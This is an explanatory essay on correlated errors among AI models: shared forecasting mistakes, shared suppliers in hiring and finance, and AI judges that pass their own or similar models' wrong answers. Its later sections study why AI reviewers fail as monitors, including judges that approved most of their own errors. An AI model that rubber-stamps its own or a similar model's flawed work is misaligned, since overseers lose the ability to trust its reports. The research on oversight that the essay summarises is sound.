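Multiple-choice exams differ greatly from most office work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasting instead. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) to get its error. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77. Some models may have seen the outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions suspected of this. By the formula for the effective number of checkers, three forecasters with errors this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

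The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share a bias, because the same outcome goes into every model's error. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither would lean towards yes or no. Spiro compares his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. His clearest evidence of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

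Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers. The forecasts had moved towards both the models' answers and the truth, and once he allowed for the movement towards the truth, he found no detectable influence from the models. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus forecasters are unusually good, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so people who know less about a subject may defer to models more than they do.

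Computer code offers a clearer case of a habit passing from models to people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants have spread the use of 42 as a default "seed", the starting value for a random number generator, but that developers' broader approaches to problems have stayed as varied as before.

Spiro's most interesting result for oversight is that, before ChatGPT, human forecasters already tended to be too confident of "yes" in the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. This suggests that the models learned human mistakes from human writing. If so, a person checking a model's work may miss an error because they would have made it too, even if they have never used AI. But this is also one of Spiro's weakest results, because five subject areas are very few and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller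 set of later questions.

Copies of a single model are even more alike. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI traders bet on the answers to questions. The price of a bet reflects the traders' combined opinion of how likely an answer is to be right. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Each started with $100 and bet on 50 questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The copies sometimes gave different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random.

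When copies of the same model bet in a prediction market, their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market got 67.6 percent of questions right, while a single copy working alone got 70.2 percent, a difference that could be chance. Forty copies did no better than five. The copies could see the current price before they bet, which might have encouraged them to follow each other, but that explains only part of the correlation. When Begin and colleagues ran the copies separately, the copies' errors still had a correlation of 0.59.

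The choice of questions probably raises these figures. Every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake on a question about a popular misconception, but this may not be true of an ordinary insurance claim. Still, the experiment is a warning to any organisation that asks the same model the same question several times and treats agreement as confirmation.

### Newer models and other suppliers

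Most of this evidence is about older models. The newest models in Kim and colleagues' data date from about the end of 2024. Jo and colleagues reused the same leaderboards, and Spiro and Begin and colleagues also tested models from 2024. A few studies have since measured errors in 2026 models.

In a company preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of standard tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. Chen then tested 67 models on open-ended mathematics, where a model has to produce an answer rather than pick one from a list. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical method based on the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 percent. Pairwise correlations can therefore understate how often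 all the models in a large group fail on the same problem.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures, because one of many models may pick the right option by luck. When Chen had the models write their own answers to graduate-level science questions, all of them got the same 12.7 percent wrong. These figures may be too high, because a mistake in the answer key or a grading program that misreads answers can make every model look wrong at once. Chen had already replaced one program that misread answers from models that wrote at length.

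*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines leading models that judge which of two answers is better. Judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between two of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download and run) was only 0.07. Adding an open-weight judge could therefore make the judges' errors much more varied, but the open-weight judges were less accurate on this test. Littlewood and colleagues described the same trade-off in software.

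*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. Its models are small, but it compares repeated answers from one model with answers from different models. Together, these studies give some idea of how much an organisation gains when it replaces a copy of its model with a different model, or changes supplier.

| Study | Task | Copies of one model | Models from one company | Models from different companies |
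|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Questions on misconceptions | 0.68 | – | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | – | 0.59 |
| Chen | Mixture of standard tests | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Judging pairs of answers | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The 0.68 figure is an average for four small models, including Llama. The 0.59 figure covers all pairs of different models. Pairs from the same family were not measurably more alike than other pairs.

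The correlations come from different tasks and calculations, so only comparisons within a row mean much. Using a different model instead of a copy reduces the correlation substantially, but it makes little difference whether that model comes from the same company or another one. If two checks each miss 5 percent of wrong drafts, as in the earlier example, about 3.5 percent of wrong drafts get past both at a correlation of 0.68, and about 2.2 percent do at 0.40. That improvement is worthwhile, but 2.2 percent is still nearly nine times the 0.25 percent that independent checks would let through.

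*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a contrary result. The errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models in the study, had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks. The weaker models' errors correlated at about 0.90, so the more capable models made less similar errors. With so few tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. Even the top of that range is below every figure in the last column of the table, which suggests that a well-chosen pair of models for a particular job can be much more independent than average. An organisation would have to test candidate models on its own cases to find such a pair.

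### Why models resemble each other

The most obvious explanation for these shared mistakes is shared training data. Companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models may pick up the same misconceptions and have the same gaps. Spiro suggests this as one cause of his results but doesn't test it. Outsiders generally can't test it either, because most companies keep their training data secret.

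*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) gives a possible example of a shared misconception. Models estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome, and over 34 such estimates the errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.96. Part of that correlation came from a single confusion between a factor's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other factors stay the same. People often make the same mistake, so the models could have learned it from human writing, but they could also have arrived at it separately because the distinction is difficult.

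The evidence of shared errors is better for models that share an origin. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture, and the clusters Jo and colleagues found tended to match the models' makers and families. Many of the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adaptations of a few originals, especially Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Two models with the same architecture may therefore often be versions of the same original model, which is a stronger connection than a similar design.

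Preference training may also make models more alike. People or other models compare possible answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) found that a chat model wrote mostly positive reviews even of books that had divided human reviewers, and they suspected preference training was the cause. Begin and colleagues tested the idea more directly with Tülu 3, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released versions from before and after preference training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier model was barely better than guessing, which may have made its errors unusually random.

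Those comparisons are the strongest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, but they cover only copies of one model. A model that becomes more confident in its answers will repeat them more consistently, so its copies will agree more, even if its answers are no more similar to those of another company's model. Begin and colleagues didn't compare models from different companies before and after preference training, so their experiment can't show that this training makes Claude and Gemini fail on the same cases.

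Models might also become alike because developers train them on other models' output. A model trained on a rival's answers could learn the rival's mistakes, which is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. Kim and colleagues did find one suspicious pair on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. On the roughly 3,000 questions that both models got wrong, they chose different wrong answers only about four times. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both for variety would have got almost none, and could have discovered this only by comparing the models' mistakes.

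## How organisations come to depend on the same models, and what fails together

An insurer can compare two models' mistakes before buying either, but it doesn't choose its competitors' models and often doesn't know which ones they use. Two insurers may buy claims software from different companies and still send every file to the same language model, because both software companies rent that model from its developer.

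Firms can also share things other than the model, and what they share affects what goes wrong.

| Shared layer | Example of a fault | Effect on the firms that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (the general model underneath a product) | It takes "dripping for months" for an after-effect of a burst pipe | The same wrong answer everywhere |
| Fine-tuning data (examples that adapt a model to a job) | Old claims that handlers settled wrongly | Similar wrong answers, even from different base models |
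| Software tools | A program passes only the first ten pages of a file to the model | No model sees the plumber's note on page eleven |
| Provider (the company that runs the model) | A bad update, or a decision to retire the model | Service stops or changes for every customer |
| Cloud host (the company whose computers the provider rents) | A data centre fails | Several providers may stop at once |

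Cost is one reason organisations use the same models. Few have the resources to build their own automated decision systems (*Algorithmic Pluralism*, 2023). Banks and insurers depend on outside suppliers for the most powerful models because these take so much capital to develop (Bank of England, *Financial Stability in Focus*, 2025). Even a bank that builds its own model may rent the computers and buy the training data.

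According to Treasury Today's account of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three quarters of UK financial firms were using AI in 2024, and another 10 percent planned to start within three years. Adoption has probably risen since then. About half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used.

It is much harder to find out how many firms depend on the same supplier. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, lists concentration among a few critical suppliers as a vulnerability. But the Board told the G20 that dependence on outside suppliers is particularly hard to monitor because data are scarce (Insurance Journal, *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

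One of the few available figures comes from recruitment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 trade-press article reporting that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used screening tools from one company, HireVue. We can use such a figure to estimate how many employers would lose service together, but not how many would make the same mistake, because one supplier may run many different models.

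According to the Bank of England, high costs and companies that own several layers favour concentration, while freely available models work against it. A free model makes a firm less dependent on any one supplier, but the firm still shares that model's mistakes with everyone else who downloads it.

### How a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that firms can lose by sharing a model that is better than what each had before, even when nothing breaks and no conditions change.

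Suppose two firms each want to hire one person. Three people apply to both, one good and two weak. A coin toss decides which firm goes first, and each firm takes the highest person on its list who is still available. A firm can use its own recruiter, who puts the good applicant first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. Or it can buy a vendor's ranking, which puts the good applicant first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent. The two recruiters judge independently, but the vendor sells both firms the same list.

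If both firms use recruiters, the first firm misses the good applicant 40 percent of the time. The second firm then chooses between the good applicant and one weak one, and its recruiter chooses correctly 70 percent of the time. (The recruiter ranks the good applicant first 60 percent of the time and second 20 percent of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the person ranked first has already gone to the other firm.) Both firms therefore miss the good applicant in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent of cases. If both buy the ranking, they hire the top two people on it, so they miss the good applicant when that person is last, which happens 15 percent of the time.

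| Choice | Chance that each firm gets the good applicant | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 44% each | 88% |
| One buys the ranking | 50.5% for the buyer, 40.5% for the other | 91% |
| Both buy the ranking | 42.5% each | 85% |

Each firm does better by buying the ranking, whatever the other does. Buying raises a firm's chance from 44 to 50.5 percent if the other firm uses a recruiter, and from 40.5 to 42.5 percent if the other firm buys too. Both firms therefore buy it, and each ends up with a 42.5 percent chance, lower than the 44 percent it would have had if the ranking had never gone on sale. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower.

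The proof needs two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top person on either list is still better, on average, than the second person on the same list. A firm that hires second then does better with its own independent ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. The second condition is that a firm hiring second finds better people left over when its rival used a less accurate ranking.

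When both conditions hold, there is always some limited improvement in accuracy that leads the firms to share a ranking and leaves them worse off. In the example, this happens only if the shared ranking puts the good applicant first between about 67 and 76 percent of the time (with the other two positions equally likely). Below that range the shared ranking isn't always worth adopting, and above it both firms gain from sharing.

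Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of mistakes a ranking contains. They always hold in the standard Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of applicants in the wrong order. They fail in the Plackett-Luce model, which fills each place on the list by a weighted draw from the remaining applicants. Sharing a ranking does no harm in that model, because an organisation that picks the next available applicant from a rival's list does as well as if it had made a new list of equal accuracy.

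The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three applicants, the shared algorithm lowers the total quality of the hires by about 4 percent. In another with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Losses this small give little reason to fear disaster, but the model shows why testing a tool at one firm isn't enough. A firm that compared the algorithm's ranking with its own recruiter's would correctly find the algorithm more accurate, and the loss would appear only in a comparison that covered every firm using it.

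### Rejected by every employer

Kleinberg and Raghavan were concerned with the quality of the people hired, but a more familiar worry is about the people rejected. In 2016 the writer Cathy O'Neil described a man whom one employer after another turned down, and who eventually learned that they all used the same algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named the general pattern "outcome homogenisation", meaning that the same people get bad results from many systems. They expected it to increase as systems shared more components. Creel and Hellman argued in the same year that such exclusion is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall, and Toups and colleagues continued this line of work in 2023.

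At the time there was little evidence from real employers. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues published a study of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that asked applicants to play online games and scored them on how they played. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. The models recommended against 41.8 percent of applications on average, and a human was unlikely to look at those further.

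Ten percent of the people who applied for four positions got no recommendations. If rejections had been independent and occurred at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent (0.418 to the fourth power). Four percent of those who applied for ten positions got none, again more than chance would produce.

Very few of these people had been assessed by the same model at two employers. The company had 555 models for 1,746 positions, and only 42 served more than one employer. But pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and twelve of the games were the same for every position. Different models that gave similar weight to the same results would often produce the same verdict. Training the models on each employer's own staff therefore didn't make them independent.

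It is unclear whether the repeated rejections were mistakes. As in Kim and colleagues' simulation, some applicants may have been a poor fit for any employer, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate measure of how good the applicants were.

The pymetrics study compared its results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The pymetrics study therefore shows that the models' decisions were correlated, but not how much of the correlation came from error.

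When Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least favoured applicant got 52 recommendations. But applicants would rarely find the positions for which they would be recommended. In a more realistic simulation, they had to make 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

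The same records show that an audit of pooled figures can miss disparities in individual positions. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics passed this test across all positions combined, recommending 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

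### The case for a shared algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. Raghavan had worked on the 2021 model, so he was probably aware of the dangers.

The main argument is about the number of jobs. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms, and each firm hires one person. If all the firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top applicant, the second hires the next, and so on until ten people are left without work. Ten are also left without work if every firm uses a different ranking, though probably not the same ten. Even under a shared ranking, an applicant rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because the higher-ranked applicants soon take other jobs.

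This is compatible with the pymetrics results. The pymetrics models compared each applicant with a fixed threshold, so any number of people could fail at that stage, but employers still had a set number of jobs to fill. Hedden and Raghavan think getting past the first screen matters little if it doesn't lead to a job. An applicant whom no human ever considers may reasonably disagree, but Hedden and Raghavan do answer the claim that shared screening must leave more people unemployed. Kim and colleagues' simulated market showed that those who do find work may even get jobs they like better.

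A shared ranking might also be easier to correct, because any discrimination comes from one algorithm. With 90 algorithms, the results also depend on which firm hires first. Real hiring can be more complicated than either case, though. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) starts from a market in which every firm interviews the same top-scoring people, and examines whether firms that anticipate each other's choices would spread their interviews more widely.

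Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that separate algorithms collect more information. In their simulations, firms hired from a pool of 1,000 people, and each firm's estimate of a person's quality contained random error. Firms hired better people when their errors were independent than when they all used one estimate.

But the best results came from averaging all the separate estimates and giving every firm the same average. If 25 estimates have independent errors, averaging them cuts the typical error to a fifth. A combined model might therefore keep the advantages of variety even when every firm uses it.

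Hedden and Raghavan admit that such a model may not be practical, because somebody would still have to gather the separate opinions. They also doubt that the errors would be independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 25 estimates cuts the typical error by only 28 percent, by the formula for the variance of an average. Correlation also weakens the case for separate algorithms, because firms whose errors are already similar lose less variety by sharing one.

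A shared system's mistakes may also never be discovered. If the only recruitment platform stops showing someone after a few employers ignore their profile, nobody will learn that they would have done well. Hedden and Raghavan find this perhaps the most compelling objection to shared systems. In one of their simulations, groups that learned separately were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify the better of two options. But they note that large platforms deliberately try out less promising options, and that firms which can't all hire the same person have to try others.

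In insurance, the equivalent is a type of claim that every insurer's model refuses, so no insurer has an approved claim of that type to learn from. If one insurer uses a different system and pays such claims, the others may learn from its records that the claims are genuine.

### When everyone can be wrong at once

The argument about the number of jobs works because jobs are scarce, so when one person misses out on a job, another gets it. Most AI outputs that need checking don't allocate anything scarce. If fifty insurers wrongly pay for a slow leak, a fifty-first can still make the same mistake. If every hospital's model misses the same kind of tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result. Hedden and Raghavan say their analysis concentrates on exclusive opportunities, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

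They offer film awards as a simple case without this limit. Nothing prevents every jury from choosing the same actor, so a shared ranking would exclude more people. They expect competition to help, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were always the same. But competition gives an insurer no reason to make different errors from its rivals, and a hospital doesn't lose patients by reaching the same diagnosis as a nearby hospital.

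Whether organisations use the same model matters most for second opinions. If two hospitals run the same model on the same scan and it always gives the same answer, the model will miss any tumour at the second hospital that it missed at the first. The patient is still likely to find the second all-clear convincing.

A combined model would help here too, by making fewer mistakes in total. But if every hospital adopted it, they would all share its remaining mistakes and would no longer be using the separate models that might have exposed them.

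### Similar models in financial markets

Shared mistakes are more dangerous in financial markets, because one firm's reaction can create a loss for the next. A fund that borrowed £90 million to buy £100 million of bonds loses half of its own £10 million if bond prices fall by 5 percent. To get back to owing £9 for every £1 of its own, it has to sell £45 million of bonds. The market can absorb that from one fund, but if fifty funds hold the same bonds because their models made the same recommendation, their sales push the price down further and force another round of selling.

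The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that trading firms might come to hold similar positions because they use the same few models or data sets, or because their separate designs converge. Firms could then sell together without any of them being reckless, because each would be responding sensibly to its own losses and would have little reason to consider the combined effect. The Bank also described a slower version, in which a flaw in a widely used component leads many lenders to misjudge the same risk. It compared this to 2008, when much of the financial system had mispriced debt together.

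The Bank didn't present either outcome as inevitable. Better risk models might keep funds from borrowing so much. Investment managers might also use AI to tailor portfolios more closely to each client, which would make their positions less alike. At the time, trading by autonomous AI didn't appear to be widespread.

The European Central Bank (2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That figure covers many different programs and does not measure how many of them would sell at the same moment.

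The European Central Bank's experiment suggests that the type of AI matters. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which everyone rushes to withdraw because others are withdrawing. Language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved in varied ways that were hard to predict. This is some evidence against the idea that language models would all panic together, but supervisors may still struggle to anticipate what they will do.

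In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data could "amplify volatility in stress" (The Next Web, 2026). Similar agents might all react at once, whereas people in a panic hesitate and disagree, which gives others time to step in. The Bank is testing AI's risks and opportunities in finance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

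These warnings rest on scenarios and experiments, and no one has traced a crash to similar AI models. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the risk is small, because correlations between firms are especially hard for regulators to monitor, according to the Financial Stability Board. A regulator could see that many funds had sold the same bonds but not know whether they sold because of their models, their lenders or the news.

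This danger is also different from the risk of investing in AI companies. Investors could lose a great deal on AI shares even if people made every trade. The Bank for International Settlements, in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, credits AI investment with helping the world economy withstand higher tariffs, but warns of growing financial fragility. Future Nexus, a blog, describes news reports of a fund that had borrowed heavily to bet on a popular theory about AI and had to sell its holdings in 2026. If the account is right, people who had read the same essay made similar trades without any AI agents being involved.

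### Interruptions of service

A shared supplier can also stop working. In July 2024 a flawed software update from the security company CrowdStrike caused computer failures around the world and temporarily interrupted important banking and payment services. The fault had nothing to do with AI. The affected banks were disrupted on the same day because they depended on the same software, not because they had copied each other's decisions or made the same bad loan.

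The Bank of England uses the incident to illustrate what might happen if banks came to rely on a few AI models to serve customers. If one or two of those models failed, many banks could be unable to make urgent payments. Bommasani and colleagues describe a milder case in recruitment, where a long failure at HireVue could delay hiring at thousands of employers.

The Financial Stability Board's report lists three factors that determine how much damage an interruption does. The first is criticality, or how much the firm needs the service. A bank can go a day without meeting summaries, but not without its payment system. The second is concentration, or how much firms depend on the same few suppliers. The third is substitutability, or how easily they can switch to an alternative. UK regulators now have special rules for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

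A second AI supplier may be a less reliable backup than a firm expects. Suppose two suppliers are each out of service for ten hours a year. If their failures are independent and can happen at any time, both will be down at once for an average of about 41 seconds a year. Now suppose both rent computers from the same cloud host, and outages at the host cause two of each supplier's ten hours. The firm will then have no service from either supplier for about two hours a year, even if the suppliers' models are completely different.

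Even an independent substitute helps only if it is available when the firm needs it. If fifty insurers name the same company as their reserve, it may not have enough computers to serve them all at once. Manual work has a similar limit, because a firm that has halved its claims department can't bring the missing handlers back at a few hours' notice.

### Outages and shared wrong answers

A shared error is harder to notice than an outage. In an outage, screens freeze, customers complain and someone calls the supplier, usually within minutes. When a model gives the same wrong answer at fifty insurers, the system appears to be working normally, and any insurer that compares its results with the others' will be reassured to find that they agree.

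An unnoticed error in a shared model can do more harm than an outage. Suppose fifty insurers each handle 1,000 claims a day using the same AI supplier. If the supplier fails for a day, 50,000 claims are delayed, but most customers get the right decision later. If the model instead misreads one claim in 500, the insurers together make 100 wrong decisions a day. After 250 working days they have made 25,000, which nobody will correct unless someone discovers the pattern.

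The two kinds of failure also need different precautions. A second copy of the same model on another company's computers protects well against an outage, but it doesn't protect against a shared flaw, and neither did Geer and colleagues' spare machine. An independent check of the decisions might catch a misread plumber's note, but payments will still stop when the service is down.

A faulty update could cause an obvious failure or one that goes unnoticed. CrowdStrike's customers knew that something had gone wrong because their computers stopped working. If an AI supplier sent out an update that made its model slightly worse at recognising slow leaks, every insurer using the model would be affected, but they might not notice because their systems would keep running. The tests they ran before buying the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because those tests were done on an earlier version.

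## When one AI system checks another

Organisations add AI reviewers mainly because AI now produces more work than people can read. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, notes that tens of thousands of software teams use AI tools to review code because AI writes it faster than staff can check it. Human judgements are also slow and expensive to collect. If an insurer's model drafts 1,000 decisions a day and a handler needs ten minutes for each file, reading them all would take about 21 full-time handlers. A second model can read the same files at once, but it may not find the mistakes a person would.

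### How a judge passes its own mistake

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. To check the solution to an equation, we only have to substitute it back in. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that this advantage can disappear when the checker has to interpret the same evidence again.

The insurer's AI judge has no answer key, so it has to interpret the plumber's note itself. If it misreads the note in the same way the first model did, its reading matches the draft, and the handler sees what looks like confirmation.

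Jin and colleagues tested this with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five collections, then judged its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without knowing where they came from. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the judge's own, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient the judges were and how plausible the errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts 60 percent of other models' wrong answers would accept 78 to 93 percent of its own.

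Hiding the answer from the judge doesn't solve the problem. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their first attempt, they made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79 percent of cases. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly reports that judges using their own answers as a reference did better on questions they had answered correctly, but worse on those they had got wrong.

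After the model had revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, between 67 and 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the collection, were still wrong and still approved. At most 6 percent had become correct.

These percentages probably don't apply to the best models or to insurance claims. The six models were small, and in a separate comparison, models accepted far more wrong answers about medical images than about everyday ones. The most common kind of error also varies with the task. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60 to 65 percent of their errors by accepting wrong answers, whereas the judges of restaurant recommendations in Chen and colleagues' study mostly erred by rejecting correct ones.

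### Judges favour models that resemble them

An insurer could avoid having a model review its own work by using a judge from another company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy. Their measure compares the models' actual agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

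similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they agree on 80 percent instead, their similarity is 0.42, where zero means that they agree no more than independent models would. For two models that are each right only half the time, expected agreement is 33.3 percent, so the same 80 percent agreement gives a similarity of 0.70.

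The full measure, called CAPA, also accounts for confidence. If one model gives two options probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and another gives them 70 and 30 percent, their agreement on that question counts as 0.66 (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), even though both prefer the same option.

Goel and colleagues used nine judges and 39 models, all from 2024, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

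Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tended to mark a larger share of a model's answers as correct when the model was more similar to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models gave more correct answers and also tended to resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. The three largest judges had correlations of 0.45 or less, so similarity seems to have influenced them less than most of the smaller ones.

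The control for accuracy is imperfect, because it used the multiple-choice results while the judges marked written answers. For example, the largest Qwen judge passed 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on multiple choice. Qwen models trained to follow instructions were unusually good at written answers, so the gap may reflect better answers rather than favouritism. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown similarity to be the cause. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

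How many wrong answers a judge passes matters more for oversight. When Goel and colleagues compared the judges with a panel that had the answer key, most judges ranked the models fairly well but passed too many wrong answers. The largest Qwen judge spotted weak models' errors well but became too lenient as the models got stronger. An organisation that tests its judge on an old model's mistakes could therefore overestimate how well the judge will catch a new model's.

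Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, the newest from December 2024. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, as Kim and colleagues also found. Similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty did not explain the trend. But they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the models failed it, so their result doesn't rule out Jo and colleagues' objection that a flaw shared by many models can make a question look hard.

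Newer models may share fewer weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether an AI agent's work meets a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

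Two judges can have a low overlap in errors without being independent. If overlap is the share of errors made by either judge that both made, independent judges that were each wrong 10 percent of the time would overlap by about 5 percent. At an error rate of 30 percent, they would overlap by about 18 percent. An overlap of 16 to 21 percent could therefore be several times what chance would produce or no more than chance, depending on the judges' error rates.

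### Why unanimous approval can mislead

In a monoculture, "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration", according to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*. A supervisor who sees three approvals can't tell whether the judges separately found the draft correct or all made the same mistake.

Suppose three AI judges review 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong. Each judge approves a fifth of the wrong drafts and all of the correct ones.

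| | Independent judges | Identical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts on which all three agree | 976 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts that all three pass | 0.4 | 10 |
| Chance that a unanimously approved draft is wrong | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 96 |

The identical judges agree more often than the independent ones but let through 25 times as many wrong drafts. A manager who measured reliability by agreement would choose the worse arrangement. If the insurer sent a claims handler only the drafts on which the judges disagreed, the handler would receive 24 wrong drafts from the independent judges and none from the identical judges.

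Researchers, too, sometimes treat agreement as evidence of reliability. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that three judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed on 95 percent of 238 samples, and says this demonstrates robustness. The judges may well have been right, but their agreement alone can't show that they were.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader, and gives an example of misleading agreement. On the 84 cases where one decision model was most confidently wrong, the language models repeated its answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 percent. The rate expected from their behaviour on similar cases was 50 percent. An organisation that used these judges to check the decision model's grades would have seen them agree with nearly all of its most confident mistakes.

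Those cases were extreme by design, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary errors. Some of the "errors" may also have been mistakes in the reference grades, since a confident grader and several judges all disagreed with those grades. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

### When a second model helps

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways an AI reviewer can be independent. It can start in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work. It can review the work once, without returning to its own earlier review. It can be free of a chain of command that encourages deference. It can be a different model from the one that did the work.

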